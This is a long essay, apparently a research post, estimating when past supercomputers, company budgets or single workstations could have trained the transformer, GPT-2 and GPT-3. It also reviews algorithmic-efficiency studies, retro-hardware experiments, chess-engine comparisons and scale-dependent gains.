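BlueGene/L and Titan were built for other work. dynomight gives BlueGene/L's price as $290 million, but according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002), the $290 million contract covered two supercomputers, both for nuclear weapons work. Titan was open to a wider range of scientists, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful* (2012) lists materials research, nuclear energy, combustion and climate science as the areas it was meant to advance. Training GPT-2 would have taken 41 hours on Titan, which would have been a modest request, but training GPT-3 would have taken the whole machine for seven months and suspended nearly everyone else's work.

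Access became less of a problem as fast machines spread. TOP500's *November 2012* (2012) lists the hundredth-fastest computer at 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on Linpack, nearly as fast as BlueGene/L seven years earlier. At a quarter of that speed, it could have trained GPT-2 in a little over six months. By the end of 2012, about a hundred organisations, most of which did not design nuclear weapons, had a computer that could have trained GPT-2.

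### Three standards of affordability

"The hardware existed" can mean that a government had it, that a rich company could have bought it, or that an ordinary research group owned it. The dates below are the earliest at which each of these seems plausible, for someone who already knew the design and could write the software. They allow roughly six months for a single training run at 25% utilisation. Most could easily be wrong by a year or two.

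| Model | National supercomputer | Large company's budget | One laboratory's workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base transformer (published 2017) | 2002 or earlier | 2005 or earlier | about 2012 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | late 2005 | about 2007 | about 2018 |
| RLHF on a model with 1.3 billion parameters (2022) | by 2008 | about 2009 | about 2018 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | late 2012 | 2012 on price, about 2017 in practice | after 2022 |

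A national supercomputer could have trained the transformer as early as 2002. InternetNews' *IBM Grabs Top 3 on Supercomputing List* reports that Japan's Earth Simulator held first place for five lists in a row until November 2004, so its lead began in June 2002. At a quarter of its Linpack speed of 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would have trained the base transformer in about four days and repeated every experiment in the transformer paper in under two months. Phys.org's report on the June 2005 ranking, *TOP500* (2005), gives 1.17 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the slowest of the 500 machines, enough to train the base transformer in about four months.

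A large company could have trained the transformer by 2005. IBM had the world's second-fastest computer at its own Watson research centre, and TOP500 lists the machine's peak speed as 1.15 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It would have trained the base transformer in 32 hours and GPT-2 in about thirteen months. Training GPT-2 within six months would have required a machine a little over twice as fast. The top machine's speed doubled about every fourteen months between BlueGene/L and Titan, which suggests IBM could have had one in 2007. By 2012 training GPT-2 would have been cheap for a company. About 325 GTX 580s could have done it in three months, and they would have cost just under $100,000 at Epoch AI's price of $300 each.

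GPT-3 would have needed about 102,000 of those cards, which would have cost $31 million, not including the computers to put them in. Several technology companies had that much money in 2012, but none was spending on that scale or had software that could train one network on 100,000 cards. Even in 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017, is a better guide to when a company could have trained GPT-3. OpenAI estimates that it took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or around 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half as much as GPT-3 took. But AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and millions of separate games are easier to spread over many chips than one language model is.

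Companies were already using enough compute to train GPT-2 a few years before it appeared. The strongest competing systems that Vaswani and colleagues list for English-to-French translation, which combined several networks, took 1.1 to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A Google project that searched automatically for good network designs took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, by OpenAI's count, on 800 GPUs. By 2017 at the latest, large companies could have trained GPT-2 if they had decided to use that much compute on predicting text.

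The dates for RLHF follow those for GPT-2 because they depend mainly on pre-training. BlueGene/L would have needed about ten months in 2005 to perform the 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the version with 1.3 billion parameters, and half that after its speed doubled again. RLHF on a model the size of GPT-3 could not have come before GPT-3 did.

The workstation standard gives much later dates. It is arguably the fairest for the transformer, since small groups with little money did much of the early work on neural networks. In 2012, five years before Google published the transformer, two GTX 580s could have trained the base model in two to seven weeks. Researchers were already running experiments this large before 2017. By OpenAI's count, a 2014 LSTM translation system took 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on eight GPUs over ten days, more than twice as much computation as the base transformer. Finding the design would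 have been harder than training it, because the experiments in the paper alone would have kept two cards busy for up to 1.6 years, not counting any failures that Vaswani and colleagues did not publish.

Workstations became powerful enough to train GPT-2 only at about the time the model appeared. A machine with eight P100s, like the one that trained the transformer in 2017, would have needed about a year and a half. Nvidia's next generation, the V100, added circuits for 16-bit matrix multiplication that were roughly ten times as fast, and eight V100s could have trained GPT-2 in under two months. Even eight H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would take about five years to train GPT-3 at 25% utilisation. A talented student working alone could have trained the first transformer years before Google did, but could hardly have trained GPT-2 any earlier than it appeared and could not have trained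 GPT-3.

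## Old networks rebuilt with modern knowledge, and modern networks run on old machines

The training times above assume that past researchers would have copied the published designs exactly. In related experiments, people have improved old networks with later methods or run recent designs on old computers.

### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, possibly the first practical use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in March 2022 for a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The experiment is small enough that Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* sets it as an exercise for students.

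The network has 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's group went through the images 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster. The forward pass needs about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per image, so the training run took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training the smaller transformer of 2017 took about 50 million times as much computation.

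Karpathy could not copy the original exactly. The images appear to be lost, so he substituted shrunken digits from MNIST, a later collection. He also had to guess details the 1989 paper left out, such as which connections between two of the layers were absent from the network. His version got 4.09% of 2,007 test images wrong, against 5.0% for the original, which is close enough to serve as a baseline.

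He then added modern methods one after another, keeping each change as he went on to the next.

| Network | Passes over the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| + modern loss function | 23 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW optimiser | 23 | 3.59% |
| + shifted copies of the images | 60 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

The 1989 network was trained to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy replaced this objective with the loss function that language models use. The network then classified every training image correctly but did slightly worse on the test images, a sign that it was memorising the training set. The AdamW optimiser helped a little. The largest gain came from shifting the training images by up to a pixel in each direction, which gave the network more varied examples. Most of the final improvement came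 from dropout. Karpathy found that rectified linear units alone made no substantial difference on a network this small.

Together, these changes removed about 60% of the errors. The effect of each step is less certain, because the rise in the error rate from 4.09% to 4.38% amounts to about six images. Karpathy also judged every change on the same test images, so the final figure is probably somewhat too favorable.

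The better network needed more computation because it trained for 80 passes instead of 23, which takes about three and a half times as long. Karpathy estimates that training it on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost 12 days. Training all five networks in the table would have taken that workstation nearly a month, not counting the changes he tried and dropped. His laptop could train all five in about 15 minutes.

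Training on 50,000 images, about seven times as many, also reduced the unmodified network's error to 2.74%, and the modern methods brought it down to 1.25%. Karpathy points out that the extra images would not have slowed the finished network down, though someone would have had to pay to label them. Training would also have taken three months in 1989, because he made 100 passes over the larger set, 30 times the original amount of training.

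Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. It had roughly as many parameters and operations as the old convolutional network but could not match its performance. This was one quick attempt, on images rather than text, but it shows that a design that excels at today's scale can do worse than an older one at the scale of 1989. He thinks residual connections and the usual normalisation methods, which keep the signals inside a network in a steady range, also matter mainly in much larger networks.

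Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have been unable to improve the system further without a bigger computer. This is fairly good evidence that compute limited neural networks in 1989, because he already knew which ideas had worked. Using 33 years of other people's research, he cut the system's mistakes from 82 to 32, but then found little more to gain. The evidence comes from one small task, though, and we can't infer much from it about 2005 or 2012, when computers were far faster.

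### Transformers on old machines

Hobbyists have run transformers on computers from the 1970s to the 2000s. Most of these machines only ran a model trained elsewhere, which is much easier than training one, but two also did the training.

The older of the two is a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll reports that this machine trained a transformer with 1,216 parameters in five and a half minutes. The model's task was to reverse a row of eight digits, which is a sensible test of attention because the network has to learn to send each digit to a place that depends only on its position. But the model has a single layer and a vocabulary of ten symbols, and it does not process language. Training it took roughly 20 million operations. At that speed, the PDP-11 would have needed well over a million years to train the smaller transformer of 2017.

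The first version of the program, in Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours. dbrll shortened this by choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network, and then by rewriting the program in assembly language with whole-number arithmetic and tables in place of exponentials. These changes didn't require a faster machine, but dbrll did work out the arithmetic on a present-day computer first and had help from AI assistants. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) says a 1960s IBM computer also trained the transformer, but dbrll gives only an estimate for that machine, of possibly a week.

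The other computer is a Macintosh SE/30. SeanFDZ's *MacMind* reports that it learned overnight to put eight digits into a different fixed order, one used in computing Fourier transforms. This model also has 1,216 parameters. The Macintosh is the newer computer but took far longer, because the program is written in HyperTalk, a scripting language for making interactive cards. Because software can make this much difference, an estimate of when a model could first have been trained can be badly wrong in either direction if it is based on a machine's rated speed.

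These two projects prove that a transformer can be trained on very old hardware, which was already clear from the mathematics, but they don't show that anyone at the time would have wanted one. A programmer in 1975 could reverse eight digits with a few lines of code, so a network that learned to do it in five minutes would have looked like a poor use of an expensive machine.

The projects that only run a model produce more impressive output. Yeo (2025) ran small language models under DOS on a range of old PCs. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes running one on a Pentium II bought for £118.88. The developer SDogAlex ran the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and a custom model for controlling the computer on a 2002 PowerBook laptop. AppleInsider's *A PowerBook G4 is barely fast enough to run a large language model* reports a similar project in which the laptop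 was about nine times slower than a single core of a modern server chip.

| Machine | Parameters | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 PC (1990s) | 260,000 | 2.1 | Yeo |
| Pentium laptop (1996) | 15 million | 0.43 | Yeo |
| Pentium II with Windows 98 | 15 million | 1.0 | EXO Labs |
| Pentium II with Windows 98 | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | EXO Labs |
| PowerBook G4 (2002) | 94 million | 2.7 | SDogAlex |
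| ThinkPad T42 (2004) | 110 million | 1.7 | Yeo |

The 6ND rule implies that training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on one. If the Pentium II trained models as efficiently as it ran them, it would need about nine years to train the model with 15 million parameters on 100 million tokens.

Yeo's models and the two smaller ones at EXO Labs also depend on text that did not exist before 2022. Karpathy trained them on the stories from *TinyStories* (2023), which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that a child of three or four would know. On this text, models with under 10 million parameters learn to write fluent stories several paragraphs long, whereas ordinary models with 125 million parameters rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. This is a hint that a narrow, simple collection of text could have made small language models look promising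 much earlier. But somebody would have had to think of using one, and then find or commission a great many children's stories.

The investor Marc Andreessen drew a much bolder conclusion, apparently about the EXO Labs experiment. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model* quotes him as saying, "We could have been talking to our computers for 30 years now." The models that ran at a usable speed, though, could only tell simple stories. The billion-parameter model might have managed some conversation, but at EXO Labs' estimated speed a 30-token reply would take 54 minutes.

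### The same result for less compute

A better way to measure how much later knowledge helped is to fix a level of performance and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained AlexNet and more than a dozen later networks on the same images, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, which meant that its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They calculated the compute each network used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed in training.

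The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It used half as many operations on each pass over the images and needed 4 passes instead of 90. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including residual connections, sparser connections between layers, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. They did not measure how much each contributed.

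The figure of 44 depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. The gain was probably between 20 and 50.

EfficientNet could have matched AlexNet in a little over three hours on the two gaming cards that AlexNet trained on for about six days. Over the seven years between the two networks, Moore's law made hardware about 11 times more efficient, doubling every two years. At that rate, a 44-fold saving equals about eleven years of hardware progress, so someone who knew the 2019 design could, on paper, have matched AlexNet with hardware from 2001.

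In practice 2001 is too early. Hardware for neural networks did not improve smoothly, and the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs alone gave a jump of perhaps 70-fold, more than the whole gain from better methods. Sparse networks also tend to use a smaller share of a chip's peak speed, so a 44-fold reduction in operations usually cuts running time by less than 44-fold. The 1.28 million labelled training images came from ImageNet, which researchers introduced only in 2009, so even a well-equipped group with the 2019 design would probably have had to wait for them.

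The 44-fold figure also leaves out the compute used to find the better network. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search over possible designs. Google's earlier search of this kind took more than 100,000 times as much compute as EfficientNet needed to match AlexNet. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes how a new capability often takes a lot of compute at first and then less as people refine it. Anyone who bases an early date on the refined version assumes that people could have skipped the compute-heavy stage.

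Hernandez and Brown considered a more direct test of what people could have discovered. They first asked what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a great deal of compute, but nobody can observe that. An alternative is to give the problem to clever physicists and mathematicians who know nothing of modern machine learning, and keep recent results from them. Hernandez and Brown judged this too expensive, and such people would also be hard to find now.

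On the other hand, they think the figure of 44 may greatly understate the progress in methods, because the count begins with AlexNet. Matching AlexNet with earlier methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and nobody has measured how much.

They also estimate that the transformer matched a 2014 LSTM system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. This estimate uses 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the LSTM system's training compute, whereas OpenAI's earlier survey gives 7.3 × 10¹⁸. The higher figure may cover several networks whose outputs the system combined. With the lower figure, the transformer used about 11 times less compute.

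GPT-2 has become cheaper to train in the same way. In January 2026 Karpathy reported a training program whose model beats GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100 chips, for $73 instead of $43,000. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, the training took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one-thirtieth of what GPT-2 took. The rest of the 600-fold fall in cost came from cheaper hardware.

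With a thirtyfold saving, BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in less than a week instead of four months, and a 2017 machine with eight P100 chips could have done it in under three weeks instead of a year and a half. So a small research group that knew how could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 two years before OpenAI announced it. Much of the saving should carry over to older machines. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, and finds that nearly all the gains between 2024 and 2026 came from needing fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Some of Karpathy's improvement may come from better training text, though, which people in 2017 might not have had.

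### Chess engines on old processors

Chess allows a cleaner comparison than language does, because researchers can measure how strongly a modern program plays on old hardware, or with its thinking time cut to simulate old hardware. Garry Kasparov was rated about 2,850 on the Elo scale of chess strength when Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat him in 1997.

The August 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 486 PC from 1994. The July 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced general processor ratings with measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old PCs, which moved the date to 1997. The chess programs available at the time reached that level on home computers in about 2006, so home computers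 running Stockfish 8 would have reached it about nine years earlier.

The 1997 date may be too cautious. The follow-up lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions a second. At three minutes a move, it could examine 1.1 million positions, which corresponds to about 3,200 Elo in the post's measurements. The forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (Zenmastur and Vinvin, 2020) discusses a rougher estimate of 2,900 to 2,950 for a later Stockfish on the same processor. These ratings all come from games between programs, so they may not exactly predict results against a human champion.

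The modern program's advantage shrinks on very slow machines. Halving Stockfish's computation lowers its rating by 14 Elo points at the top of the measured range and by 335 at the bottom. Programs based on neural networks do worse. Leela Chess Zero, for example, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in version 12, but its parameters take up about 20 MB, and Vinvin recalls that a typical 486 had 4 to 8 MB of memory. Zenmastur thinks an unusually well-equipped PC could have held the network and that writing the software would have been the main problem.

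In the reverse experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, while good home processors had become only 8 times faster. By this measure, better programming explains 50 to 70% of the improvement over those eight years. The 32-fold software gain is close to the 44-fold gain in seven years for image recognition, although the chess result comes only from very fast games.

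Stockfish 8 could run on an old PC, but programmers of the time would have found it hard to develop on one. Its developers test a change by playing thousands of quick games, in which the program examines a few million positions per move. Even at one million positions per move, one game would take the 1995 Pentium more than three and a half hours, and a thousand games about five months.

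## How much the transformer would have helped at smaller scale

Modern chess programs lose much of their advantage on very slow machines, and the transformer may too. Whether anyone developed it further could have depended on how much better it performed than other small models on ordinary computers.

### A gain that changes with compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat a compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale, though it is usually quoted as a single number, such as the 44-fold saving over AlexNet. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse than the old one.

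Whether f(C) changes depends on how quickly each method's loss falls. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss down to zero, and the first step is to subtract this floor, called the irreducible loss. Suppose that what remains falls as C^−0.05 for the old method and as C^−0.10 for the new one, and that the two are equal at 10¹⁴ FLOP. The new method then needs only a tenfold increase in compute to match a hundredfold increase for the old one, which gives

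f(C) = (C / 10¹⁴)^½

The new method's gain is 10 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁰, but only 0.1 at 10¹², where it needs ten times as much compute as the old method. A researcher who compared the two at 10¹⁴ FLOP would see no difference and might reasonably drop the new method.

If the two exponents are equal, f(C) is constant, and one small-scale experiment shows how much the new method helps at any scale. If they differ, the new method is a scale-dependent innovation, and a small-scale experiment can be badly misleading.

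### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues first measured the smaller improvements since 2017 by taking a present-day transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapping one component at a time for an older version. Normalising the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after gave a 1.87-fold gain. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and the AdamW optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent. If the gains multiplied, four of the newer components would together have given a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once made a difference of only 1.33.

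They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a compute efficiency gain of about 77 times.

The transformer's loss above the floor fell as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067, so f(C) grows roughly as C^0.28 and doubles whenever compute rises about twelvefold. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the steeper slope came mostly from the original design rather than from later refinements.

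Even the 29-fold gain involves some extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the fitted curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10¹⁷. The smallest models are also odd to compare, because nearly all of their 1.6 million parameters are in the embedding table for the 50,257-token vocabulary, which both designs need.

A more obvious objection is that the LSTM had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that two layers did worse at every size they tried, and that earlier work found one layer competitive at around 10 million parameters. This is a good defence for small models but a weaker one for the extrapolation to 2017, because deeper LSTMs might have done better with more compute. The researchers concede that more thorough tuning could improve the LSTM's scaling, and that they found very little earlier work on how to scale one.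 *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports competitive results for a modernised recurrent network, so the gap between the transformer and the plain LSTM may not hold for recurrent networks in general.

The transformer's advantage also depends on the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably helped the LSTM, but they let each correction to the LSTM reach back through only 32 tokens, which may have hurt it.

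Results from speech recognition independently support this. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found that LSTMs were better at small sizes but that transformers improved faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for LSTMs. A researcher with little compute would have been right to prefer the LSTM on that task.

### From small models to the whole decade

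Gundlach and colleagues also used their curves to estimate how much language-model training improved up to 2023. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they put the total gain over the LSTM at a factor of 3,360. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between model size and data accounts for another 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow together. Everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6.

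Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed progress, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper's first version gave a similar share for the two changes, 91%, at a larger budget.

The total gain is much less certain. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, it could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

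The reconstruction was meant to explain a larger estimate, a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. That estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to published results for about 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and say they never directly observed so large a gain. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, implies a nine-year gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold, a range far wider than the gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

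Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to them, but Ho and colleagues were only quoting Hernandez and Brown's estimate for translation. The estimate of 7.2 barely changes with scale because the statistical model assumes that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size. Versions of the model with varying exponents fit the historical data about equally well. The published record therefore can't show whether the gain grows with compute, which makes the controlled experiments more valuable despite their size.

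Much of the measured progress may have come from better training text, a separate problem that Anson Ho has since raised in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho says the best version of this argument is in Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Researchers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models, and both can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given score.

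Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. The newer collections gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes 3.7, as measured by ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They warn that their models may be too small to show gains that grow with scale. They think the main value of the newer recipes was to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

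This is a serious objection to reading the 22,000-fold figure as a measure of invention. It barely affects the comparison between LSTMs and transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues trained both on the same text, and every recipe Patel and Han tested was already a transformer. But it suggests that a researcher in 2005 might have gained more from collecting better text than from any later refinement of the transformer.

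### Ideas that help only later

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also found that some ideas need scale. They estimate that the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50, by comparing its smaller and larger versions with older translation systems that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, respectively. The second comparison overstates the gain, because the older system combined several networks, which takes much more compute for a little more accuracy.

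For their own experiments, Sanderson and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time.

| Technique | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model less efficient but barely harmed the larger one. Some of the exact values are doubtful, because the larger model reached a slightly lower loss with either technique than without it, which should mean a gain above 1. The first two techniques, which the researchers class as independent of compute, also became less useful as the model grew. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that a test at one size can give the wrong answer.

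A transformer normally runs several attention calculations side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. When it generates text, it has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in memory. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, proposed multi-query attention, in which all of these calculations share a single set of keys and values. This divides the amount of stored data by the number of calculations. Training took about as long as before (13.0 microseconds per token instead of 13.2), and translation quality hardly changed.

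In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors says that the method's benefits were "not immediately apparent" because people tested it on small models, for which memory was not a major concern. As models grew, the method became an important part of systems such as Google's PaLM. But Shazeer's tests had already shown that it made the part of the network that writes the output run about twelve times faster. Anyone who cared about the cost of generating text could have seen the benefit in 2019 without a large model. The method looked unremarkable mainly to people who judged it by training efficiency.

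### What a group would have seen in 2005 or 2010

Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a rough idea of how a 2017-style transformer would have compared with an LSTM when less compute was available. One node of BlueGene/L, about as fast as a good desktop PC of 2005, could do 10¹⁵ FLOP in eight days at a quarter of its peak speed. A single Nvidia GTX 580, released in late 2010, could do 10¹⁷ FLOP in three days. The table shows the loss each design would reach with these amounts of compute and with an amount typical of the first transformers.

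| Compute (FLOP) | Who could afford it | LSTM loss | Transformer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Owner of a PC, 2005 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 10¹⁷ | Owner of one gaming card, 2010 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 10¹⁹ | Google's transformer team, 2017 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The first and last rows lie outside the range the researchers used to fit the curves, so they are less reliable than the middle one. Still, the transformer's lead in loss is only slightly smaller at 10¹⁵ FLOP than at 10¹⁹. Its compute-equivalent gain shrinks far more, because at small scale a little extra compute improves a model a lot, so the LSTM needs little extra compute to catch up. A careful researcher with a PC in 2005 could probably have seen that the transformer was better.

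The transformer would have been better, but both models would have been very poor. A loss of 5.4 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. Nobody could have guessed from its output that models with the same design would later write essays. With a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP, switching to a transformer would have helped about as much as buying a few more PCs.

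The transformer's advantage could also easily have disappeared. At a loss of 5.3, the fitted curves imply that the LSTM needs about six times as much compute as the 2017-style transformer, but the individual training runs imply only about 2.2 times as much. Using plain gradient descent instead of AdamW raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.67. Adam, on which AdamW is based, dates only from 2014, and layer normalisation from 2016. A group that thought of replacing recurrence with attention in 2005, but lacked these other techniques, might have found no advantage. Even with present-day knowledge, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when each update used more than 128 passages.

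So the transformer would probably have had a small lead in 2005 or 2010, and researchers might well have overlooked it. But they may not have needed a bigger computer to see the design's promise. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that people can extrapolate from small experiments. A group in 2010 could have trained both designs at five or six sizes, plotted the losses and noticed that one line was steeper. That would have taken patience and a lot of tuning, but not a supercomputer. It would also have taken the habit of comparing slopes, which few people in the field had before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2020. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of today's leading laboratories use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is true, but it is weak evidence about how small an informative experiment can be.

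More compute makes a scale-dependent idea easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a terrible implementation would then beat the LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. The essay also uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates to calculate that the total gain would have fallen from 21,400 to 155 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the transformer. It would therefore still have been the most valuable idea of its period if training runs had stayed small, though much less valuable than it became.

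### The right kind of processor

These gains are all measured in operations, but two computers that perform the same number of operations per second may suit different designs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a name for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Its main example is neural networks. Hooker argues that most of the necessary methods existed decades before the field took off, but that ordinary processors (CPUs) held neural networks back because CPUs carry out instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

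Hooker does not discuss the transformer, but the argument applies to it. The transformer processes a whole passage at once, which keeps far more of a GPU busy than reading it token by token, as a recurrent network does. On a processor that does only a few operations at once, this saves almost no time, because most of the work still has to be done in sequence. Recurrent networks can also keep more of a GPU busy by reading many separate passages in parallel, but that takes more memory.

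A researcher with a 2005 PC would therefore have benefited from the saving in operations but not from the extra speed of parallel work, which was a large part of what made the transformer attractive to Google. By 2010, a gaming card could have supplied that speed to anyone willing to write the software. BlueGene/L, with its thousands of nodes, would also have suited the transformer's parallel work well.

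Some later improvements depend even more closely on the chip. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the attention calculation to make better use of a GPU's small, fast memory. It saves hardly any operations, but it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Someone who invented it in 2005 would have had no suitable GPU to run it on.

The hardware lottery can also work against good ideas. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs, and asks how many other ideas people have abandoned for such reasons. Hardware can't fully explain why the LSTM lost to the transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap in operations, and that count doesn't depend on how well a GPU can run them in parallel. If their curves are right, the transformer would also have beaten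 the plain LSTM on serial processors, given enough of them, but by a smaller margin and after a longer wait.

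## How much compute the search for new methods used

The comparison between LSTMs and transformers is between two finished designs, so it leaves out the compute and time spent finding the transformer. Finding a method takes many experiments, most of which fail, and the failures use compute and time too. A computer can be fast enough to train a model but too slow for the search that leads to it, a problem gwern called a "Catch-22".

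### A catalogue of 36 methods

The most systematic evidence comes from Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by restricting compute. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. From each innovation's original paper, he estimated the total FLOP of the published experiments, mainly by calculating and adding up the compute for every model in the paper. He also estimated hardware capacity, the combined FLOP/s of the chips the researchers used.

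| Method | Date | Published experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹³ |
| AdamW | November 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| ZeRO | October 2019 | negligible | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not known |

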